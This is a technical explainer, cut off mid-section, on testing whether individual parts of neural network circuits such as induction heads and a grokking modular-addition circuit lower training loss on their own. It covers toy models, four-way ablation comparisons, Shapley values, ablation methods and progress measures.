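# Testing whether each part of a neural circuit lowers the loss on its own during training

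## What it means for part of a circuit to pay for itself

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. Researchers who take trained networks apart often find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Most circuits have several parts, and some of those parts look useless by themselves. This is puzzling because the usual training procedure makes small changes that improve the network's performance immediately. It cannot build a part in advance for another part to use later. A part pays for itself if it improved performance during training without the other parts of its circuit, rather than becoming useful only as they formed.

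### Loss, gradients and attention heads

The training loss measures how badly a network predicts its training data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. The loss on a token is 0 if that probability is 1, and log 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if it is one in five.

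Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if only that weight moved a little. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Training produces a long series of networks, so researchers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saved dozens of them for each of several kinds of model to watch one circuit form.

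The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every position in the text as having a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Later layers get the results of earlier layers through this stream, which does no processing of its own.

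Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds a transformed version of the weighted sum of values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the stream at position $i$. A head "attends" from $i$ to $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to ask what one of them contributes.

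### The induction circuit on "A 0 B 1 A"

The induction circuit is a pair of heads in different layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The correct continuation is 0, because 0 followed A the first time. The labels are random in every new sequence, so nothing that the network retains from other sequences can supply the answer. Singh and colleagues break the computation into five steps:

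1. At the position of "0", a head in the first layer attends to the previous position, which holds "A". (The same head attends from "1" to "B".)
2. That head copies the content of "A" into the residual stream at the position of "0". The stream there now holds two things, the label 0 and the fact that A came before it.
3. At the final "A", a head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from what the first-layer head wrote at each position, and its values from the labels.
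4. The query for "A" matches the key at the position of "0", since that key carries the copied "A". The attention goes there and not to "1".
5. The second-layer head copies the value it finds, the label 0, to the output and so raises the probability of 0.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the previous-token head. Steps 3 to 5 make up the induction head, which does the matching and copying.

Without the previous-token head, the position of "0" holds no information about the token before it, so the query for "A" has nothing to match. The algorithm needs two layers because the two positions share no information at the start. Without the induction head, the previous-token head still copies "A" into the residual stream at the position of "0", but nothing uses it. Singh and colleagues conclude, "Presumably, neither the previous token nor the induction head are useful on their own". Yet ordinary gradient descent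 produces both heads in many models.

Olsson and colleagues identify an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token (copying). In their language models, induction heads appeared rather suddenly, within a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of training for the large models. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. One-layer models, which are too shallow to contain the circuit, never formed induction heads and never gained much of the advantage. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and consider it relevant to safety research because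 an undesired behaviour could also appear abruptly. If each part of a circuit lowers the loss on its own, the loss should fall in a series of small steps as the circuit grows, but if the parts form together, the loss may change very little until the circuit is nearly complete.

### Four histories of a part

Suppose that a finished network contains a previous-token head on which an induction head depends. How might it have got there?

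A part of a circuit may have had stand-alone value, meaning that it would have lowered the loss if added to a network without its partner. This seems doubtful for the previous-token head but quite plausible for the copying done by the induction head. The task of Singh and colleagues has five possible labels, so uniform guessing gives a loss of log 5, or 1.61. Before the circuit forms, the loss falls by more than half and levels off at log 2, or 0.69, which is what a network gets by dividing its probability equally between the two labels in the context. To do this, the network has to copy labels from the context to the output, but it doesn't need to do any matching. However, the heads that do this early copying may not be the ones that copy in the finished circuit. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the predictions early in training but had stopped doing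 so by the end.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced an induction circuit to three numbers: $\alpha$ for attending from each label to the item before it, $\beta$ for matching the query item to what $\alpha$ retrieved, and $\gamma$ for sending the retrieved label to the output. All three start at zero. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at zero, attention spreads evenly over the whole context, including the correct label, so a small positive $\gamma$ lowers the loss slightly on its own. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't affect the output while $\gamma$ is zero, so they have no gradient at that point and can't lower the loss without $\gamma$. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always emerge in a fixed order.

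A second possibility is that the part had an own use, meaning that it lowered the loss in a way unrelated to the circuit. For example, the word after "and" is hard to guess, but it is much easier if the word before "and" was "salt". A previous-token head, which attends one place back, can therefore raise the probability of "pepper" without a second layer. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models have many similar heads, which implement what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the current token B together change the probability of C. An own use like this also gives the part stand-alone value when the loss is averaged over all the data, but the improvement is on predictions that the circuit does not make.

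Some training data removes the previous-token head's independent use, which is predicting the next token from the preceding one. In a sequence of random tokens where one stretch occurs twice, the preceding token helps predict the next one only through the repetition. A previous-token head therefore can't lower the loss until something like an induction head can use its output. Small two-layer transformers trained on such sequences still form the circuit, so the independent use is not necessary for the circuit to form. It may still be how the circuit forms on ordinary text, and the argument doesn't rule out another independent use that nobody has thought of.

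The third candidate is joint emergence, in which the parts grow together and each is useful only to the extent that the others are already present. Random initial weights may start this process, since no part is entirely absent at first. An untrained first-layer head spreads its attention over many earlier tokens, including the previous one. An induction head that matched against this blurred mixture would help slightly, and a sharper previous-token head would then help slightly more. On this view, the initial weights hold faint versions of the circuit and training amplifies one of them, though it is hard to predict which. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) considers a transformer with three layers and one head in each. Any two of the heads could form the circuit, so three possible circuits compete. The one made from the second and third layers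 tends to win when one of its own weights starts large, but the full results are more complicated than a rule that the circuit with the largest initial weights wins.

Finally, the part may have grown without lowering the loss until its partner formed and used it. Many weights contribute to a behaviour such as attending to the previous token, and some of them also have other functions. A change that helps elsewhere in the network can therefore strengthen the behaviour as a side effect, and random drift can strengthen it too. In joint emergence, by contrast, the part grows because its partner is already weakly present.

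These histories can follow one another in a single run, and a role can have a different history from the head that fills it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with roughly one billion parameters through their published checkpoints. Induction appeared early in all of them, at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, but the heads that carried it out changed substantially over the rest of training. A head that joins late can be useful immediately because its partners already exist, so its usefulness doesn't show how the original pair formed.

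### What a step of gradient descent guarantees

Gradient descent generally lowers the loss at each step, but it does not follow that every part of a circuit trained this way lowered the loss.

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step. If the step is small enough, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

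No term in the sum is negative, so the loss of the whole model falls unless the gradient is zero. (In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of data and take steps of finite size, so the loss can rise at a given step even though the trend is downward.) Each derivative describes what happens when one weight moves while all the others keep their *present* values. If a part's partner is half formed, the derivative measures the part's worth next to that half-formed partner. Stand-alone value is the part's worth in a model without the partner, and it can be zero throughout training even if the part's worth next to its partner is positive at every step. The two are probably confused because each weight seems to have its own share of the improvement in the sum.

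### Two toy models

Two models with only two weights show how this can happen. Let $a$ be the strength of one part and $b$ the strength of the other, with 0 for absent and 1 for fully formed. In the product model the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2 .$$

Only the product counts. With $b$ at zero the loss is ½ whatever the value of $a$, and the same holds the other way round, so neither part has stand-alone value. The downhill push on each weight is

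$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a\,(1-ab).$$

The push on $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the push on $b$ is proportional to $a$. If both start as small positive numbers, both pushes are weak and the loss hardly moves. Each small gain in one weight strengthens the push on the other, so both grow faster and faster. The loss still stays nearly flat for a long time because it depends on the product of two small numbers. Then the product becomes large within a short stretch, and the loss drops sharply. As $ab$ approaches 1, the factor $(1-ab)$ shrinks and learning levels off. The resulting plateau and sudden drop look like a phase change, even though both weights change smoothly. If both weights start at exactly zero, they never move, because the gradient there is zero. That point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises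 in others, and the plateau is the time training takes to get away from it.

This account of sudden drops comes from Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022). They start from a task that depends on a single component, such as learning one number with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\tilde a)^2$, where $\tilde a$ is the model's estimate. There the push is proportional to the remaining error, so the loss falls fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau. Their main example has two components: the network has to learn a table of numbers $a_i b_j$ by adjusting two vectors $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$. The push on $\tilde a$ is then

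$$a\,(b\cdot\tilde b) - \tilde a\,|\tilde b|^2 .$$

The first term pulls $\tilde a$ towards the correct vector with a strength that depends on how well $\tilde b$ is aligned with its own target. The second term shrinks $\tilde a$. Random vectors with many entries are barely aligned with their targets, so at first the shrinking dominates and the loss falls a little as the incorrect initial values shrink. The loss then plateaus while the correct components are still small, before dropping steeply. The product model is the same example with one-entry vectors, and it leaves out the initial shrinking. Singh and colleagues extended the example to three vectors and proved that the plateau there comes from a saddle point.

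Jermyn and Shlegeris expect longer plateaus where more components have to be in place. But when a table is a sum of many such products, a random start has many chances to be partly right, and with enough products the plateau vanished in their experiments with plain gradient descent. So several interacting components do not always produce a sudden drop. They left open whether every sudden drop comes from interacting components, and it would be a mistake to infer from the shape of a loss curve that components emerged jointly.

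The own-use model adds one term:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 .$$

The new term rewards $a$ by itself, as ordinary text might reward a previous-token head. The push on $a$ becomes $b(1-ab) + (1-a)$, which is close to 1 at the start even if $b$ is zero, so $a$ grows immediately. The push on $b$ is still $a(1-ab)$, so $b$ still has no value on its own. But because $a$ soon becomes large, $b$ can grow without the two having to build each other up slowly.

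When $a$ and $b$ start at small equal values, both models finish at $a = b = 1$ with a loss of zero. In both, setting $a$ to zero at the end removes all the improvement the pair had made on the shared term. Neither the final weights nor this test shows that the models had different training histories. The same difficulty applies to real circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that removing an induction head from a final model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

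## Choosing what to compare and which loss to measure

Removing a part while its partner stays in place measures only the part's effect alongside that partner. To test whether each part lowers the loss on its own, a researcher needs four losses from the same moment of training: with neither part, with part A only, with part B only, and with both. The rest of the network stays the same in all four cases.

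### The four-way comparison

Write $L_0$, $L_A$, $L_B$ and $L_{AB}$ for the four losses. Then

$$S_A = L_0 - L_A, \qquad R_A = L_B - L_{AB}, \qquad I = R_A - S_A = L_A + L_B - L_0 - L_{AB}.$$

$S_A$ is the stand-alone value of A, and $R_A$ is its removal effect. The interaction $I$ is how much more value A has when B is present. Swapping A and B leaves $I$ unchanged, so B's presence adds exactly as much to A's value as A's presence adds to B's.

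Here are the results for the two toy models early in training, at $a = b = 0.1$, with zero standing for an absent part:

| | Product model | Own-use model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| A only | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| B only | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Both parts | 0.490 | 0.895 |
| Stand-alone value of A | 0 | 0.095 |
| Removal effect of A | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Stand-alone value of B | 0 | 0 |
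| Removal effect of B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In both models, removing A raises the loss by as much as the pair together lowers it, which is 0.010 in one model and 0.105 in the other. On its own, A doesn't lower the loss at all in the product model, but it provides about nine tenths of the pair's reduction in the own-use model. We can therefore tell the models apart by measuring the loss with only A present, but not by removing A alone.

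Tests of a component's importance often assume that $I$ is zero, meaning that removing the component has the same effect whether or not another component is present. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this assumption frequently fails in neural networks, because heads interact through the residual stream and later components compensate for missing ones.

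Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain the difference between removing and restoring. If a component needs both A and B (an AND gate), breaking either one in a working run changes the output, but repairing only one in a broken run does nothing. If it needs just one of them (an OR gate), repairing either one restores the output, but breaking only one does nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections inside a circuit. Connections that matter on removal but not on restoration belong to AND gates, and those with the reverse pattern belong to OR gates. Connections that matter both ways add their effects together.

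Restoring a part that comes late in the circuit can be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Pasting the neuron's activation from a working run into a broken one restores the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head copied. For the same reason, an induction head in the B-only condition has to recompute its output without the previous-token head. Its output from the intact network would already include the previous-token head's effect.

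The sign of the interaction is also easy to misinterpret. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removed attention heads and selected feed-forward components separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was 1.806 less than the sum of the separate damages, and the study interprets such a shortfall as redundancy. But the product model also has a shortfall: the joint damage is 0.010 and the separate damages add up to 0.020, even though neither part can replace the other. The AlphaMed-8B result therefore fits components that depend on each other at least as well as components that duplicate each other.

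When parts really do back each other up, removing them together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads help copy that name to the output. The model's raw score (logit) for the right name normally exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. A part can therefore have plenty of stand-alone value even if removing it has little effect.

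Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 on the same task. With the other nine heads replaced by their averages, adding a previous-token head was slightly harmful, changing the margin by −0.020. Its interaction with an induction head reached 0.282 at its largest across all settings of the other eight heads. This looks like the product model. However, the result covers only one task in a fully trained network. The head may be useful on its own on other text, and the pattern may have been different earlier in training. Checking for an earlier difference requires repeating the ablations across training checkpoints.

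Early gains are tiny, about 0.01 in the toy models, and variation between batches can easily be larger. All four losses should therefore come from the same batch. Aghilar and colleagues also use the same sampled replacement values for all four. They prove that sharing these values makes the measured interaction less noisy, provided that the losses of combinations that differ by one part rise and fall together closely enough.

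### What Shapley values do to the credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, reduces these comparisons to one number per part. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, define it as an average over orders of addition. Add the parts one at a time, note how much each lowers the loss when its turn comes, and average over every possible order. With two parts, A comes either first, where it contributes $S_A$, or second, where it contributes $R_A$. Its Shapley value is therefore

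$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_A + R_A).$$

The parts' Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, while the effects of removing each part separately don't always do so. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied Shapley values to single neurons in image networks, setting absent neurons to zero.

In the product model each part gets 0.005. In the own-use model A gets 0.100 and B gets 0.005. B gets credit in both models, although it never lowers the loss without A. The averaging mixes the two quantities that the four-way comparison separates, so very different pairs can end up with the same shares:

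| How the parts relate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Stand-alone value of each | Removal effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Each helps separately | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Either one is enough | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |

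The last column alone doesn't show whether each part lowers the loss on its own. In a larger circuit that needs all $n$ of its parts to lower the loss, each part gets $1/n$ of the gain, even though none lowers the loss on its own. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) notes that Shapley values miss joint effects when features combine non-linearly, and it measures those effects with a second-order difference of the same form as $I$.

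Scores for pairs have a similar weakness when three parts have to work together. Aghilar and colleagues show this with three random binary inputs, where the correct label is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Any two inputs are useless for predicting the label without the third. Some standard interaction scores give every pair zero, while others give values of plus or minus a quarter that reflect the three-way effect. For a circuit with three parts, reporting all eight losses, one for each subset of the parts, is safer.

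### How finely to cut the circuit

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods of explaining models by how each one removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures and how it summarises the feature's influence. These methods mostly remove inputs rather than internal components, but researchers studying circuits must make the same choices, after first deciding what counts as a part.

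In the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues, only the copying half of an induction head lowers the loss at the start of training. A researcher who tested the whole head would find some stand-alone value and wrongly credit the matching half too. Testing the head's query, key and value computations separately would distinguish copying from matching. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) splits heads this way and uses Shapley values to divide each head's importance among the three computations, although the four-way comparison would be more informative here.

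Dividing the circuit into more parts takes more computation, since $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations, and it also changes the Shapley shares. Kumar and colleagues show that counting a duplicated feature separately alters the credit of every other feature. In the product model, A gets half the gain. If two identical heads can each do what B does and the researcher counts them separately, A's share rises to two thirds. If B instead consists of two necessary steps that are counted separately, A's share falls to one third. The network behaves the same in all three cases, and A's stand-alone value and removal effect don't change either, as long as all of B is added or removed together.

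Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer, and then moving to heads, neurons and finally single connections. In the last step, which they call path patching, the researcher changes only what one component receives from another. This is particularly useful for finding how a component is useful on its own, apart from the circuit. Cutting only the connection from a previous-token head to the induction head removes the previous-token head's contribution to the circuit but leaves its direct effect on the output, including any help it gives in predicting "pepper" after "salt and".

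### What "without" means

Setting a weight to zero in the toy models removes the part completely. In a real network, it may also disrupt later layers, which have adapted to the part's usual output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts wrong or contradictory information, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of how useful the part is.

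Spoofing can occur in the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" if a researcher replaces the previous-token head's output at "1" with its output from another sequence, where the preceding token was A. The induction head may then find its match at "1" and confidently predict the wrong label. This raises the loss above that of a model without previous-token information, so the removal effect looks too large.

There are several candidates for the replacement value:

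- Zero is simple and removes everything, including the part's average output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation.
- The mean over a dataset removes information about the particular input but keeps the average output in place, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) prefers it as the conservative choice. It misses any benefit that comes from the average itself.
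- An activation from another input is at least one that the network really produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can actually occur. If the two inputs differ in one respect only, the test can target a single piece of information, but a badly chosen input causes exactly the spoofing described above.
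- Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage, and call this optimal ablation. On the task with Mary and John, the damage for the median component was 11.1 per cent of the damage from zeros, 33.0 per cent of that from means and 17.7 per cent of that from activations taken from random other inputs.

Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from using zeros instead of the best constant entirely to spoofing, since a constant carries no information about the input. If they are right, most of the typical effect of zeroing a component on this task is unrelated to what that component contributes. The best constant for A may depend on whether B is present, so a four-way comparison needs a new search for each condition.

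Absent parts can also be reset to their values at initialisation. This measures what a part has gained since the start, which seems the most natural comparison for a question about training, but it is the wrong measure of stand-alone value because random initial weights may already contain a weak version of the part's partner. Suppose that both weights in the product model started at 0.01 and have now reached 0.1. Resetting absent parts to 0.01 gives losses of 0.4999 with neither part, 0.4990 with either one, and 0.4901 with both. Each part appears to have a stand-alone value of 0.0009, about 9 per cent of the gain from both, but all of that value comes from the partner's starting weight, since the loss still depends only on the product. The reset is suited to studying joint emergence, because it measures a part's progress alongside a weak partner.

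All four conditions need the same replacement. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared pasting activations between inputs with setting components to zero, on the same circuits. The measured effects differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases and by as much as 0.852, and the paper treats the two methods as different operations rather than two estimates of one quantity. Taking the stand-alone value from one method and the removal effect from the other would therefore create a spurious interaction. It is sensible to repeat the comparison with a second replacement value and distrust any conclusion that changes.

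### Loss on all the data or on the task

A researcher studying an induction circuit will naturally measure the loss where induction is possible, such as on repeated random tokens. This makes a small effect easier to see. If a circuit matters for one token in a hundred, an improvement of 0.5 nats on those tokens lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.005 nats.

Measuring only the loss on the circuit's task also hides own uses. In the own-use model, the first term stands for the circuit's task and the second for everything else that A helps with. On the first term alone, the four losses are 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.490, exactly as in the product model. Gradient descent responds to the loss on all the training data, so the test of whether a part lowers the loss on its own should use that loss. The task loss then shows where the benefit came from: if A has stand-alone value on all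 the data but none on the task, it has an own use.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most as a performance measure for exploring a circuit, because components add to logits roughly independently. But they warn that damaging a model can raise this difference by making the wrong answer less likely. Probabilities are harder to interpret, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the model's top answer.

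The loss is also a nonlinear function of the logits, which can produce an interaction between parts that work independently. Suppose a model chooses among five labels, and two parts each add 2 to the logit of the correct one. The loss is 1.61 with neither part, 0.43 with either one and 0.07 with both. Each part has a stand-alone value of 1.18 but a removal effect of 0.36, so the interaction is strongly negative even though their contributions to the logit add up. This nonlinearity can't make a helpful part look useless, though, because a part that raises the correct logit without its partner and leaves the other logits unchanged has a stand-alone value above zero.

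Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the simplest version, engineers add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss of the product model with A only is 0.5005 instead of 0.500, so A has a stand-alone value of −0.0005. A part with no partner and no use of its own then shrinks, which makes it harder for the part to grow by drift before its partner develops. The penalty matters a great deal in studies of grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It is best to report the prediction loss and the penalty separately, since only the prediction loss measures whether the part improved predictions. Some optimisers, such as AdamW, shrink the weights in a separate step, so the logged loss already excludes the penalty.

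### An ablation that doesn't remove a head

All of this assumes that the code removes the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that did not.

Each head in a layer produces its own vector $z_h$. GPT-2 places these vectors side by side and multiplies them by a single matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore

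$$\sum_h z_h W_h ,$$

where $W_h$ is the block of the matrix that belongs to head $h$. Setting $z_h$ to zero before the projection removes one term of the sum. The faulty code instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the finished sum. Suppose that two heads produce the numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the projection turns them into $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$. Removing the first head should leave $(z_2, -z_2)$. Zeroing the first slot of the output leaves $(0,\; z_1 - z_2)$, which still contains both heads. The mistake is easy to make, because the output has the right number of slots and the code runs without an error.

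Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on GPT-2 small with a copying task. Each prompt consists of four common words followed by the first three again, and the model should produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The results were similar on the smaller DistilGPT2 (r = 0.001, again with no overlap). Huang's code now includes tests that confirm an ablation zeroes the requested slice before the projection, changes no other slice, and leaves the original output intact once it is switched off.

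The audit also shows a problem with using accuracy as the measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of the simple additions that Huang used as a comparison task. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no ablation could lower it on the additions. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks, and Huang used it for all the main comparisons.

### Control components and seeds

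Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a removal effect needs a baseline. To guard against picking heads that looked important by chance, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and measured them again on the other half. On the new prompts, removing one of the five raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average. None of the random sets Huang used for comparison had as large an average effect. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads.

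Matching by layer matters because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Huang drew the replacements only from heads outside the chosen five, but this isn't always possible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* notes that when a group contains more than half of a layer's heads, an exactly matched control has to include some of the group.

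The comparison with addition tested whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, which was suggestive (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a larger run, where the difference for the chosen heads shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2 the difference was clear (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that the heads in GPT-2 have a real effect on copying but doesn't claim that they carry out induction. All of these ablations used zeros, so spoofing may account for some of the effect.

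An interaction needs its own control, in which a component outside the circuit replaces the partner. Gong and colleagues provide a good example. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and shift in the model's output. They then tested whether removing each set revealed the known backups, scoring the result so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing the real heads scored 0.94 and removing the matched sets averaged 0.40, so general damage could not explain the effect. For the induction circuit, the equivalent control would replace the induction head with another second-layer head whose removal does similar damage, and check that the interaction with the previous-token head disappears.

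A random seed can control different parts of an experiment. Aghilar and colleagues use five seeds to vary the prompts, and Huang uses seeds to vary the examples and the control sets, so both experiments measure trained networks that stay the same throughout. Adding prompts makes the measurements of those networks more precise, but it can't show whether the circuit would have formed in the same way in another training run. Testing that requires training again from new initial weights.

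For a claim about training, each training run counts as one observation, however many tokens the researcher uses to measure it. If an effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five of five runs would be positive one time in 32, so five runs is a reasonable minimum for a claim about direction. Estimating the size of the effect takes more runs. The researcher also has to identify the parts in each run by what they do, since the previous-token head may be head 3 in one network and head 7 in the next.

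## Tracking progress measures across checkpoints

The four-way comparison describes a network at one moment of training. A progress measure follows a mechanism through time: a researcher computes it at successive checkpoints to see how far the mechanism has formed. Comparing several such curves with the loss shows which parts appeared first and whether the loss was falling when they did. The method needs no retraining, so it suits a training run that already exists. It has four steps:

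1. Work out how the finished circuit computes its answer.
2. Define a number for each part that is low when the part is absent and high when it is complete.
3. Compute every number at every checkpoint, including the initial weights.
4. Compare the times at which the numbers rise with the times at which the loss falls.

Step 2 causes most of the difficulty. A number meant to describe one part shouldn't depend on whether the other part works. For the previous-token head, the number can be its average attention to the previous position. For the induction head, it has to be computed from the head's weights or measured with an artificial first-layer output. The more obvious choice is the prefix-matching score, which is how much the induction head attends to the token after the earlier copy, but this tracks both heads. It stays low without a working previous-token head, however well the induction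 head's own weights are set up to match.

### Restricted and excluded loss

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs at once. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

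Nanda and colleagues concluded from the finished weights that the network places numbers on circles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding (the first set of weights) supplies the cosine and sine of this angle. Write $u$ for the angle of $a$ and $v$ for the angle of $b$. The attention heads and neurons then add the two angles with the identity

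$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

and the matching one for the sine. The output weights turn the results into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each possible answer $c$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies clearly separates the two answers. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

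This circuit's parts can be either its frequencies or the steps within each frequency. Each frequency can raise the correct logit without the others. The steps within one frequency depend on each other, much as $a$ and $b$ do in the product model, because the cosines in the embedding do nothing for the circuit until the neurons multiply them and the output weights use the products.

To follow the circuit as a whole, Nanda and colleagues split the logits $Z$ into waves in $a$ and $b$. Let $\bar Z$ be the constant term and $Z_{\text{key}}$ the waves at the five key frequencies. The two measures are then

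$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(\bar Z + Z_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(Z - Z_{\text{key}}).$$

The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the circuit's output is kept, and the excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when that output is removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies should raise the loss only slightly in a network that has only memorised.

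If a researcher computes the restricted and excluded losses on the training pairs, those are two of the four losses in a comparison where A is the general circuit and B is the memorised answers. The restricted loss is the loss with only A, and the excluded loss is the loss with only B. The ordinary training loss is the loss with both, and the loss from uniform guessing, log 113 or about 4.73, is roughly the loss with neither.

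Nanda and colleagues found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | near zero | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The gap between the excluded loss and the training loss, which measures how much removing the general circuit raises the loss on the training pairs, grew for 8,000 epochs while the training loss hardly moved. The test loss improved only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering on unseen pairs. Runs with four more seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases came at different times, and each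 network learned its own set of three or four frequencies.

### How a circuit can pay when the training loss is near zero

During circuit formation, the network already predicts the training pairs almost perfectly. The general circuit still grows, even though it can't lower the training loss much further. Better test performance can't explain this growth, because training never uses the test pairs.

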